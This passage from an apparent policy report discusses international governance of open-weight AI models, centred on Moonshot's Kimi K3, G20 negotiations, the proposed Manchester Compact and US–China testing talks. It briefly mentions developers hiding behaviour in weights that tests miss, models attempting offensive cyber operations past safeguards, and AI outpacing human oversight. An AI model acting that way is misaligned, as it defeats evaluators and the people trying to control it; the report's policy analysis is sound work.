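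| Publication, 27 July | Order Hugging Face not to carry the weights | Other sites could carry them |
| Afterwards | Require filters from hosts and exclude K3 from public systems | People can run private copies |

The White House says Moonshot got around the controls at the first two stages. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, Trump's senior technology official, alleged that the company had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used such chips in Thailand. If so, November's rule might have made training harder, since it also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Thailand. But The Straits Times cites a Bloomberg report that Moonshot had agreed with Alibaba to use about 20,000 Nvidia chips, so losing access in Thailand might not have stopped Moonshot.

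Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. The Chinese embassy called his comments "entirely unfounded". The timing also raises doubts. Anthropic withdrew Fable on 12 June, days after its release, and restored access on 1 July, 15 days before K3 came out. NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* quotes a pseudonymous commentator who claims that K3 was already in internal evaluation in April or May. Moonshot could still have used Fable's answers in a late round of fine-tuning, or learned from earlier Claude models. *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) reports that Anthropic had previously accused Moonshot of more than 3.4 million exchanges through fraudulent accounts.

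Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and a place on the Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it. Moonshot published K3's weights as scheduled, five days after Kratsios's accusation. A listing could have made it harder for Moonshot to get chips for its next model, but it could not have withdrawn K3.

During the hosted launch, CAISI and its British counterpart found that K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Once copies existed, governments could use this result to warn defenders and advise cloud companies, and could prepare for the successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot weakened that model's cyber functions before release, and it had more reason to fear its own government's licensing rules than the threat of foreign sanctions.

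### Safety or trade rivalry

Critics suspect that Washington's concern about Chinese open models is more about competition than danger. Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* attributes the recent scrutiny to cybersecurity fears and the popularity of China-linked models. The government's record partly supports the critics. In August the White House left Chinese open models out of its safety tests, and Bessent's threat of sanctions concerned stolen intellectual property. Uren, who agrees with much of the House report, finds it "a bit handwavy" about the specific security risks to companies.

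The report's position on distillation also suggests an economic motive. It proposes stopping Chinese developers from copying American models without permission, while giving American open-model developers lawful access to frontier models for training. That distinction protects the companies that paid to develop the frontier models, but someone who downloads the resulting weights to plan a cyberattack gets the same help whether or not the training was authorized.

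A model's origin can still be a legitimate concern in government systems, because a developer could hide behaviour in the weights that ordinary tests miss. That risk is a much weaker reason for a general ban, since it is unrelated to what criminals could do with the model. If the purpose is to prevent misuse, the same test result should have the same consequences for an American model and a Chinese one. A hosting rule could meet that standard, unlike a ban on Chinese models.

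### Building safer open models at home

The House report also recommends a national programme for American open-weight models, with public computing power, shared testing facilities and government customers. Hedlin proposes that the government promise to pay developers, only on delivery, for models that meet set standards of performance and safety. He thinks the total would have to be tens of billions of dollars. He also suggests that closed-model companies sell other American developers the right to distil their models.

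Paying on delivery would let the government set safety conditions without a licensing law. It could require a model to withstand a worst-case fine-tuning test before the developer got paid. Companies that now use Chinese models because they are cheaper could then switch to an American one with better safeguards. Criminals would have no reason to switch, and a more capable American model could help them if its safeguards failed. The programme would therefore improve safety most if it produced methods, such as better data filtering, that Chinese developers also adopted. Hedlin compares sharing these methods to the United States sharing nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

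He also argues that the United States would be more credible if it had frontier open models of its own. If it proposed rules that applied only to Chinese models, China could see them as a pretext for weakening its AI industry. Rules that also restricted American developers would be harder to dismiss.

### What one government cannot do alone

Chip controls can delay a foreign model, and hosting rules can make it less convenient to use. Just Security argues that export controls may provide time but can no longer determine who leads in AI. Defenders can use that time. But no government can make a foreign developer submit its final weights and wait for a decision if the developer can do without that country's chips, websites and customers.

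If the United States had blocked K3 on Hugging Face, everyone else, including attackers with targets in the United States, could still have downloaded it from a single server in a country without such a rule. Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* quotes its technology editor's view that you "can't stop software at the border" and should strengthen your own defences instead, advice that suits software threats better than biological ones.

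Broad bans can make a review harder to arrange. A Chinese company that expects to be banned regardless of its test results has little reason to show its weights to an American reviewer. China's government could order the company to delay publication, but it would need its own reasons, especially if American developers could still publish without a comparable review.

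## What the G20 can agree, and what it has agreed on AI

China and the United States would each have more reason to make their developers wait for a review if the other did too. Both countries belong to the G20, where each could make that commitment in front of the other. But the G20 can normally adopt only what all its members accept, and they have not yet agreed to have any AI model reviewed before release.

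### How the G20 reaches agreement

The G20 began in 1999 as a meeting of finance ministers and central bank governors. National leaders have met since November 2008, near the height of the financial crisis. The members are 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). Together they produce about 85 percent of the world's economic output.

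The G20 has no founding treaty, permanent staff or court. A different member holds the presidency each year, and its government sets the agenda, invites guests, hosts the meetings and writes the first drafts. The United States holds the presidency in 2026 and will hand it over to the UK at the Miami summit. Officials known as sherpas negotiate the leaders' text line by line over several months. Ministers for finance, foreign affairs, technology and other subjects hold their own meetings, and the leaders can then adopt what the ministers agreed.

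G20 members don't vote. They agree on a text when nobody objects strongly enough to block it, so a single government can get a sentence removed. The others often save the sentence by adding a phrase such as "where appropriate".

If the negotiations succeed, the members issue a joint text, usually a communiqué or declaration. If they fail, the presidency can publish a chair's statement in its own name, which summarises the discussion without committing anyone else. Some texts combine the two. After finance ministers met in Bengaluru in February 2023, India published a chair's summary with a footnote explaining that Russia and China had not agreed to two paragraphs about the war in Ukraine.

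Members can also disagree about what counts as consensus. In November 2025 the United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit and argued that South Africa could publish only a chair's statement without American consent. Most of the other members adopted a joint declaration anyway, and President Trump then said he would not invite South Africa to Miami. The UK could follow the Johannesburg precedent in 2027 if the United States objected to its text on AI, but the text would then include no promise from the United States, where OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are based.

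Even a joint communiqué isn't legally binding. It has the most effect when leaders use it to assign a task to a particular body, as they did after the financial crisis.

### From a leaders' statement to banking law

On 2 April 2009, at a summit in London, G20 leaders created the Financial Stability Board (FSB) to help prevent another financial crisis. The FSB, which has a secretariat in Basel, replaced a smaller forum that the G7 had set up in 1999. Its charter creates no legal obligations, but its members commit to applying international financial standards and to letting other members review how well they do so.

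In 2008 governments rescued failing banks with public money because they had no orderly way to close them. One of the FSB's early tasks was to draw up a list of powers that national authorities should have for dealing with such banks, including the power to make a bank's investors bear its losses. This standard became law in the EU through the following steps.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2009 | G20 leaders create the FSB |
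| November 2011 | Leaders meeting in Cannes endorse the FSB's standard on failing banks |
| April 2013 | The FSB publishes a peer review of its members' laws |
| May 2014 | The EU adopts a directive on failing banks |
| January 2015 | Most of the directive's rules start to apply |

The whole process took five years and nine months. The peer reviewers could not order anyone to change a law, but they could publish which powers each country lacked, and ministers and investors could read the results. Governments still sometimes fell behind. International regulators agreed the last part of the Basel rules on bank capital in December 2017, to apply from 2022, but American regulators did not propose their version until July 2023.

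### Why an AI forum could copy the FSB only in part

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has compared an international forum on AI to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which he chaired from 2011 to 2018. In both fields, a failure in one country can harm people in others. A bank that collapses in New York can ruin its creditors in London, and someone in London can use a model published in Beijing to attack a hospital. Both fields are also too technical for leaders to settle the details at a summit. The FSB shows that governments can delegate such work to specialists without a treaty, and that the United States and China can both take part.

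FSB peer reviewers examine countries' laws and supervision but leave inspecting individual banks to national authorities. An AI forum could similarly check whether each member has a competent testing body and a procedure for acting on its findings. This would be manageable because the forum would not have to test models such as Kimi K3.

But bank supervisors already had considerable power when the FSB began. A bank needs a licence and can lose its business if it ignores the licensing authority. Few governments have such power over a company that publishes weights, so members of an AI forum would have to create much of the authority that FSB members only had to extend. Bank supervisors can also correct many of their mistakes, for instance by ordering a bank to raise more capital, while a reviewer who wrongly clears an open-weight model has no such remedy.

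The FSB's pace would also be a serious problem, because open models took months to match closed ones in 2026. The EU's rules on failing banks began to apply three years and two months after G20 leaders endorsed the standard. If leaders endorsed a standard for AI models in Manchester in November 2027 and countries acted equally fast, their laws would begin to apply in January 2031.

The political conditions also differ. In 2009 governments had just spent enormous sums rescuing banks, and the United States wanted stronger international standards. The AI-related attacks of 2026 have not caused damage on that scale, and the United States now opposes international controls.

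### The Osaka principles of 2019

The G20 began discussing the digital economy under China's presidency in 2016, and Germany held the first meeting of digital ministers a year later, according to a ministerial text in the archive of the G20 Research Group. In June 2019, under Japan's presidency, ministers agreed on the G20 AI Principles, and leaders welcomed them at the Osaka summit later that month. The ministers took the principles from a recommendation that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had adopted in May. This extended the principles to countries outside the OECD, including China, Russia and India.

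The G20 has five principles for people who develop or use AI, covering shared benefits, human rights and fairness, transparency, safety, and accountability. Under the safety principle, an AI system should work properly and pose no unreasonable risk in conditions of "normal use, foreseeable use or misuse". Developers can foresee that someone will remove an open-weight model's refusals, so one could argue that a developer who ignores this possibility falls short of the principle. But the principles don't specify who should judge whether a risk is unreasonable, and they don't require anyone to make that judgment before release.

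The OECD revised its own version of the AI principles in 2024 and now recommends mechanisms to override, repair or safely decommission an AI system that risks causing undue harm. A developer can follow this advice with a hosted model but not with weights that people have already downloaded.

The principles have influenced later policy mostly by giving governments a common vocabulary. G20 leaders reaffirmed them in New Delhi in 2023 and promised a "pro-innovation" approach to regulating AI, so the emphasis on innovation predates the American presidency. AI has also come up in the G20's financial work. CADE's *G20 supports digital innovation while calling for stronger safeguards* summarises a statement that mentions AI's potential to improve cyber resilience and its possible effects on the economy, which central banks may need to consider.

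### What ministers adopted in Chapel Hill

On 1 and 2 September 2026, technology and innovation ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. They adopted a joint statement and a shorter set of policies, the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that consensus in the G20 was "no small feat". According to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*, China and Russia agreed to the non-binding principles. Both texts are in the name of the ministers "who assembled in Chapel Hill", wording that would allow for an absent member such as South Africa.

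The adopted principles do not advise countries to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI, though several reports said they do. The claim appears in Business Standard, in InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026), and in the headline of TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026). The reporters may have relied on an earlier draft or on how American officials described the agreement.

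| Subject | What the ministers adopted | What it means for reviewing open models |
|---|---|---|
| New rules | Apply existing sector rules where appropriate, and aim new ones at gaps | A government could treat the release of dangerous weights as a gap |
| New regulators | Nothing | Members can create one |
| Testing | Support for trials, test facilities and "regulatory sandboxes" | The purpose is mainly to bring products to market |
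| Delay | Consider the cost of late or forgone adoption | Opponents can cite this against a 30-day hold |
| Open-weight models | Nothing | No exemption and no restriction |
| International action | Voluntary cooperation and national sovereignty | No basis for an international veto |

A regulatory sandbox lets a company test a product under supervision with some of the usual rules relaxed. The test can reveal dangers, and the ministers want governments to use the results to improve their regulations. But a company enters a sandbox to sell a product sooner, whereas a pre-release review may keep a product off the market.

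The preference for sector rules is the most important part for open models. A financial regulator can supervise a bank that uses AI to approve loans, and a medical regulator can assess AI software that reads X-rays. But when Moonshot uploads weights usable for either purpose or for a cyberattack, neither regulator is responsible for the upload. A government that relied only on sector rules would therefore miss its last chance to prevent a dangerous release. The principles allow new regulation for "novel considerations" that existing law can't adequately address, which seems to leave room for a review before release. They also recommend updating the rules when technical capabilities change.

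In their joint statement, the G20 ministers encouraged access to "secure and trustworthy AI models". Supporters of open weights can emphasise the word "access", while supporters of review can emphasise "secure". The ministers also affirmed that "consumers will determine which AI models best meet their needs". Consumer choice works for price and quality, but it doesn't protect a hospital from a criminal who chooses a model that helps him attack it.

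Another passage discusses using AI to compare test data from different countries and reduce duplicate testing. It concerns trade in all kinds of products, but the same reasoning could support mutual recognition of model reviews. The ministers also encouraged better "measurement science for AI", which model reviewers need.

Some people in Chapel Hill were dissatisfied with light regulation. According to InfoCom, the European Commission's Henna Virkkunen supported innovation but warned of new threats from AI and called for close international coordination. Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis also spoke of the need for international standards and oversight. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed, advising governments in remarks quoted by Business Standard to regulate "practical and actual harm" and leave product safety to companies. If governments wait for an open-weight model to cause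 harm, copies of it will already be beyond control when they act.

### Atlanta, and the American plan for Miami

The G20's foreign ministers met in Atlanta during the same presidency and failed to agree on a text. AI may not have been the obstacle, since foreign ministers also deal with wars and sanctions. The leaders' declaration covers those subjects as well as technology, so a dispute over them could prevent a joint text in Miami even if every member accepted the paragraph on AI.

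Trump is due to host the leaders at his golf club in Doral, near Miami, on 14 and 15 December. According to Business Standard, the Carolina Principles will be presented to them for formal adoption. Adoption would raise the principles' political standing without making them binding. If the leaders can't agree on a declaration, the ministers' agreement will still exist, and Trump can praise it in a chair's statement.

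The US government does not want the summit to create any new G20 mechanisms for governing AI, according to The Next Web's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*. The G20 decides by consensus, so other governments could not create even a working group without US agreement. The Next Web argues that a country with most of the leading developers gains less from international oversight than countries with none. Developing countries that neither build models nor regulate them effectively have the most to gain from common standards but are the least able to insist on them.

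Some of those countries might not welcome a review of open weights, though. A start-up in Indonesia or Brazil can adapt a free model that it could not afford to build, and delaying that model's release would do it some harm. Such countries would find it much easier to support a standard that lets most models through quickly than a general presumption against publishing weights.

### The Manchester Compact

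The UK plans to move in a different direction once it holds the presidency. In September Andy Burnham promised to put AI at the centre of the British agenda and to seek a single set of global principles and standards, according to klaipeda.diena.lt's *Andy Burnhamas*. When he proposed the Manchester Compact to a committee of MPs on 30 November, he listed four safeguards, which 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out as follows:

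- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks with governments and the public, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept out of the hands of bad actors.

None of the four mentions open-weight models or requires a review before release. But several would be difficult to apply to published weights, whatever the British government intended. If "step in" means that the developer must be able to stop a model, no open-weight model can comply, though almost any can if the requirement is that whoever runs the model can stop it. A developer of open weights can report what it finds in its own tests, but often can't see incidents on other people's computers.

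The wording about bad actors is the hardest to reconcile with open weights, because developers who publish a model's weights cannot choose who downloads them. Read literally, this safeguard would rule out publishing any model that could seriously help a criminal. A more practical reading would require developers to keep dangerous capabilities from such people, which they could do by filtering the training data or by withholding the weights of only the most dangerous models. Negotiators would have to choose one reading or leave the wording vague enough to allow both.

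The third safeguard comes closest to a pre-release review. An independent expert could satisfy it either by testing the final weights before publication or by auditing the developer's procedures once a year. For a hosted model, the annual audit might be enough, because the developer can fix what the auditor finds. For open weights, the Compact would have to specify that the check happens before release.

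### AISI's letter and its proposed standards

Burnham based his warning on a four-page letter to him from the UK's testing body, the AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026). The letter is dated 29 November, and the government published it the next day. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces the exchange in which he read parts of it to MPs. AISI wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence that this was speeding up development. It described how far this could go as "highly uncertain", including whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without any human involvement.

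According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, AISI believes, with much uncertainty, that on the current course AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. AISI also says there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

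These passages are about losing control of AI during its development, which is a different problem from the misuse of downloaded weights. A rule that applied only at release would not cover a dangerous system that a company built but never published, and a rule about AI research inside companies might do nothing about a finished model like GLM-5.3. The Compact could cover both problems, but if the British government concentrates on self-improving AI, open weights may get little attention.

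Still, AISI's doubts about safety techniques matter especially for open models, which, once downloaded, have only the safeguards in their weights.

Downing Street promised that AISI would publish details of new international standards for discussion before the Miami summit. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* describes them as technical standards. Their value for open-weight models will depend on details the announcement leaves out, especially whether testers should retrain a model to find its worst-case behavior or only test the version the developer submits. Burnham also offered AISI's expertise to other countries, which could help governments that want to check a model but have no testing body.

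Technical standards may be easier to agree than a rule on which models can be released. Two governments can use the same test for cyber skills even if one would block a model with a high score and the other would only warn the public. The Carolina Principles already support international standards that specify a result and leave the method open. British negotiators could therefore present AISI's proposals as a way to carry out what ministers accepted in Chapel Hill.

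### The year before Manchester

The leaders will meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, 347 days after the Miami summit ends. In between, the British government has to draft a text, take it through the ministers' meetings and settle disputed wording with the other countries' sherpas. Burnham accepts that the world can't wait until the Manchester summit to act, according to The Straits Times.

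If open models remain four to seven months behind closed ones, models as capable as today's best closed systems will probably be available for download by the summer of 2027. Governments that want to prepare before then will have to act under their own laws or reach a smaller agreement first. For instance, they could start trying out AISI's tests on new models as soon as AISI publishes the details.

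It isn't clear how much Burnham will propose in Miami. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that he will outline his ideas there. But Politico, as retold by the Greek news site enikos.gr, expects him to avoid any substantial step at the summit and start private talks instead. Both reports could be right if he describes his aims in general terms and leaves the text for later. Politico's sources also said few people knew what form the Compact would take.

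### Reasons to expect an agreement

Governments have more reason to act than they did a year ago. Burnham said Britain's National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He also said attackers had used AI tools against the Department for Work and Pensions, which had to take some services offline, though investigators had not established who was responsible. Such attacks threaten every G20 member, including those that compete in AI.

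Some of the largest companies want common rules too. In a November essay summarised by IBTimes UK, Dario Amodei proposed legislation that would include testing, auditing and independent evaluators. The Associated Press reported that, on the day Burnham addressed the committee, Amodei said Anthropic was delaying the next stage of its latest model's development by six weeks to make the model safer.

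On 4 December, executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon attended King Charles's launch of the Dumfries House Principles for AI. Under these voluntary principles, developers and deployers should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", so a developer of open weights would bear some responsibility for what others do with them. But The National reports that the principles are not designed to shape future regulation, and the companies it lists include no Chinese developer.

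The UK can also offer technical expertise, and a government that dislikes international regulation may still want good test results. The Associated Press puts the annual budget of the American testing body at about $10 million, one eighth of AISI's. The two countries already work together, and in September Burnham announced a partnership with the United States to use AI to defend critical infrastructure.

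At Chapel Hill, the United States, China, Russia and the EU agreed on a text about emerging technologies. It committed them to little, since ministers stayed free to make their own policies. A Compact with equally flexible wording could pass in Manchester. In it, states might ask developers to cooperate with testers, which the American government already encourages, and recommend AISI's standards to any country that wants them.

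### Reasons to doubt it

A Compact modelled on current American practice would have a large gap, because the White House reportedly left open-weight models out of its voluntary tests. To cover them, Burnham would have to persuade Trump to accept an international agreement on testing that his administration has declined to do at home. Trump, who will still be president in November 2027, wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. The British plan can't depend on him changing his mind, though he could do so after a serious attack, or if China made an attractive offer in its talks with the United States.

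China's position is uncertain too. It supported the Carolina Principles and in October proposed its own export licences for the weights of large models. But in the week of the Chapel Hill meeting, a social media account linked to its state broadcaster accused the United States of using safety boundaries to control the technology, according to Business Standard. Chinese officials may therefore suspect that a British or American tester would hold their companies to a stricter standard. They would also have to consider what a foreign tester could learn from unpublished weights.

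The passage on national sovereignty that ministers adopted in Chapel Hill gives every member an easy answer to the UK. A government can welcome the Compact, say that it will develop its own policy, and change nothing. The G20 could make this harder by arranging peer reviews like the FSB's, but the United States opposes new mechanisms of this kind.

The UK's access to models is not guaranteed either. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. If the report is correct, even a company that calls for mandatory testing can refuse a respected tester when participation is voluntary. AISI can download open weights without asking the developer, but only after release.

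The most likely result in Manchester is a general statement on human control, transparency and independent checks, perhaps with a reference to voluntary standards. Unless the American position changes, the members are unlikely to all promise to hold back dangerous weights until someone has reviewed them.

### A smaller group of willing states

The UK doesn't need every member's consent to begin. According to The National, it wants to use its presidency to build a regulatory coalition of the willing. An unnamed senior figure describes a similar approach in the Politico analysis, and another person says success would be a huge victory for middle powers. Politico compares the plan with the coalition of the willing for Ukraine, which Britain and France lead. After almost two years, that group still has not put its planned security guarantees into practice.

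The FSB's history is more encouraging for a small group of countries. Its predecessor began in 1999 with the G7 countries, and the G20 expanded it into the FSB in 2009, after the financial crisis convinced more governments that they needed such a body. Countries that develop tests and procedures for AI now could have them ready when others want to join.

Such a group could include the EU, which already has binding rules for the most powerful models, and countries such as Canada, Japan and South Korea. Members could test new models together, publish the results and require a review before their public agencies use a model. If enough large customers required the same review, some developers would submit their weights early to avoid losing sales.

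But most of the leading open-weight developers are in China, and the group has no direct control over them or over the main American ones, such as Amazon, Meta and Nvidia. Only a few well-known open-weight developers, such as Mistral in France, would be in a member country. If the group made Mistral wait 30 days while Moonshot and Amazon could publish at once, it would put its own company at a disadvantage and delay few of the most capable models. The group could avoid this by requiring a hold only for models that would be the first open ones with a particular dangerous skill. Its members could still test foreign models on the day they appear and warn hospitals, banks and software companies about what they find.

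## Other routes to agreement: the G7, US–China talks, testing institutes and the UN

A coalition of middle powers could test foreign open models but could not delay the release of most of them, because their developers are in China and the United States. Several other forums include one or both of these countries. Some have agreed on testing in general terms, but none has agreed that developers must wait for a review before publishing weights.

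| Forum | Who takes part | Are the US and China both there? | What it can decide | Record on testing or open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 | Seven rich democracies, the EU and guests | Only the US | Statements and voluntary codes | A 2023 code recommends testing before release |
| US–China dialogue | Two governments | Yes | Whatever both accept | Plans to exchange practices for testing before release |
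| Network of testing institutes | Nine countries and the EU | Only the US | Shared test methods | Joint tests of published open models |
| AI summits | 28 countries and the EU in 2023, over 100 countries in 2026 | Yes | Declarations and company pledges | Companies promised in Seoul to assess their models |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | All UN members | Yes, but the US objects to the panel | Scientific reports and discussion | No rule on either |
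| World AI Cooperation Organization | China and countries that join it | Only China | Depends on its founding terms | Aims to align technical standards |

### The G7 lunch at Évian

About a dozen technology executives joined the G7 leaders for a closed lunch on 17 June. Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules for AI, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. Amodei suggested that its members cooperate on structured access to frontier models, countering cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and a chip trade that excludes China. Sam Altman asked for a forum that would set testing standards and give impartial analysis of what models can do. Canada's Mark Carney likened such a forum to the Financial Stability Board and agreed that the United States could lead the coalition.

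The executives envisioned a group of democracies. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Chris Lehane described a forum for "the different democratic countries" and hoped common standards would help them keep access to frontier models. Five days earlier, the US government had barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

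Canada and Japan depend on closed American models, so keeping that access is a good reason for them to adopt a testing standard. It gives Moonshot no reason to delay releasing its weights, because the forum would not include China. Access to closed models also becomes less valuable to everyone as open models improve. Executives from Meta and Mistral, which publish weights, attended the lunch, but none of the reported guests came from a Chinese developer.

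Amodei's June proposal is hard to combine with his 27 July statement that testing has to be global and include Beijing. A coalition could write the standards first and invite China later, but if it also kept chips from China, Chinese officials would have good reason to suspect that its safety tests served the same purpose.

The lunch produced no binding commitments. Through its Hiroshima AI Process, the G7 had already adopted a voluntary code of conduct in 2023 that recommends internal and independent testing before deployment. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) argues that voluntary standards are only suggestions. It points to the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 created in 1989 to fight money laundering. FATF can blacklist a country that ignores its standards, which makes banks elsewhere wary of doing business there. A similar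 blacklist for AI would hurt a company that sells hosted access abroad much more than one that gives its weights away.

### The US–China dialogue, from San Francisco to Shenzhen

In San Francisco in November 2023, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva the following May, according to Fudan University. AI came up again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two countries to begin talks and agree on a protocol. The protocol's purpose was to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*. Keeping a model away from such groups is hardly possible once its weights are public.

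In September, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng agreed on an "incident line" for AI emergencies. According to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*, Bessent also wanted the two sides to agree on the main dangers, and mentioned uncontrollable agents and cyberattacks by non-state actors. Trump and Xi confirmed the plan in Washington that month. Both governments promised a dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting incidents. Their texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence".

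In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). Such an exchange would not oblige either country to test anything. It might also leave out open models if American officials describe only their own practice, since the White House reportedly excluded such models from its tests.

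Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. They were due to settle the details of the incident channel that day, according to Daily Sabah. The Chinese account in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) doesn't mention the channel. It reports Xi's view that the two countries should coordinate more closely against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Two days before the meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

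After the trip, Bessent announced a different result, telling CNBC that both presidents wanted humans involved in any military decision that AI makes. The two governments did not put this in any written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither has explained how anyone would monitor it. Biden and Xi had made a narrower statement in 2024, about human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The two countries seem able to agree on such a principle fairly quickly, but a review of open weights would also require them to agree on a procedure.

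### What an incident channel could do about open weights

Kimi K3 shows how the channel might help. The British and American institutes published their first results about four days before Moonshot released the weights. If the institutes had found something alarming, they could only have asked the company to wait. With an official channel, Washington could have sent the evidence to Beijing, which has power over Moonshot.

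For this to work, the two governments would have to count a worrying test result as an "incident", even though nobody has been harmed yet. Both would also need people who can judge the evidence and act on it within days. An alert sent after publication would still be useful, because Chinese and American companies could start repairing the same software flaw.

### The case for starting with open weights

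Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper argue in The Wire China that open-weight models are an unusually promising subject for talks between the United States and China. Their main reason is that anyone can examine published weights, so neither government has to trust the other's description of a model or build special facilities to check it. Casper also co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, the study of filtered training data.

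They also think that the two governments want similar things. The US government sees open models as a source of innovation, and China relies on them to modernise its industry. A serious attack using an open model could turn the public in both countries against such models. Because people everywhere use these models, it is harder to treat one country's progress as the other's loss. Chinese companies produced 41 percent of the models that people download from Hugging Face, even though China blocks the site.

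The US and China already do some safety testing of open models. Last year China's internet regulator urged developers of open models to look harder for security flaws, and a government-affiliated think tank tested 15 open coding models for misuse and other risks. In the US, CAISI has tested DeepSeek's models. Loke and Casper suggest starting with a technical working group, which could later develop shared standards for high-risk open models and perhaps red lines for closed ones too.

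Open weights make a promise easier to check, but mainly after release. Suppose the US and Chinese governments promise that their developers won't publish a model that scores above a certain level on an agreed cyber test. If a Chinese company publishes one anyway, American testers can download the weights and find out within weeks, and Chinese testers can do the same with an American model. Neither could do this so easily with a closed model. The risk of being caught gives both governments a reason to keep the promise. During the review, though, the weights are still secret, so the two governments have to rely on each other's reviewers or let foreign reviewers in.

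Some Americans would start with issues other than open weights. Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress (2026) wanted the United States and China to discuss loss of control and ways to slow AI development. These concerns apply just as much to closed models, and most frontier companies are American. An agreement on open weights alone would mostly restrict Chinese developers.

### What stands in the way

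That imbalance is probably the biggest obstacle. A 30-day hold on open weights would apply to both countries on the same terms, but it would delay far more Chinese releases than American ones. China could reasonably ask for something in return, such as a similar hold on closed American models or fewer restrictions on chips. But the US tightened its rules on remote access to chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

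Loke and Casper warn that either side may be tempted to use safety standards against the other. Bessent would not have reassured Chinese officials when he said after Shenzhen that keeping American laboratories ahead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, a remark reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

Testing has also become more sensitive. The think tank CNAS (2024) considered an exchange of testing standards and procedures politically achievable, partly because testing mostly concerned civilian uses. That is less true now that models can break into hardened browsers. The American benchmarks for cyber skills are classified, and officials are unlikely to show them to China. The two countries could still compare methods, such as how many attempts to give a model or how to retrain it, without sharing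 the tasks.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) argues that without agencies able to evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise the next step, an agreement between leaders produces "a channel rather than a process". High turnover among senior American officials every four years makes this work harder. In the United States, CAISI has the experience with open models, but the June order has the NSA decide which models are covered. China's filing system mostly tests what chatbots say to users. Each government would first have to choose which of its agencies should take part in talks.

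### Joint tests by the safety institutes

Testing institutes in friendly countries already have a forum, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members can agree on measurement methods, but they can't require a developer to submit a model.

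In the network's first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B. They tested its general knowledge, its command of several languages and its tendency to invent facts when answering from a given text. The exercise showed that small differences in method could change the results. A later exercise used open-weight models from Mistral and Google to compare safeguards in ten languages. Open-weight models suit joint testing because every institute can run an identical copy.

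These results matter for mutual recognition. Suppose two countries both block models that score above 50 on a cyber test. One country's institute uses the developer's recommended prompt and gets 52, while the other's leaves it out and gets 48. The countries would reach opposite decisions about the same weights. A difference like this is realistic, as CAISI found when it left out GLM-5.2's recommended prompt.

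But the developers had already published these models, and neither exercise tested what the models could do after hostile fine-tuning. The joint British and American test of K3 came closer to a pre-release review, at least for the weights.

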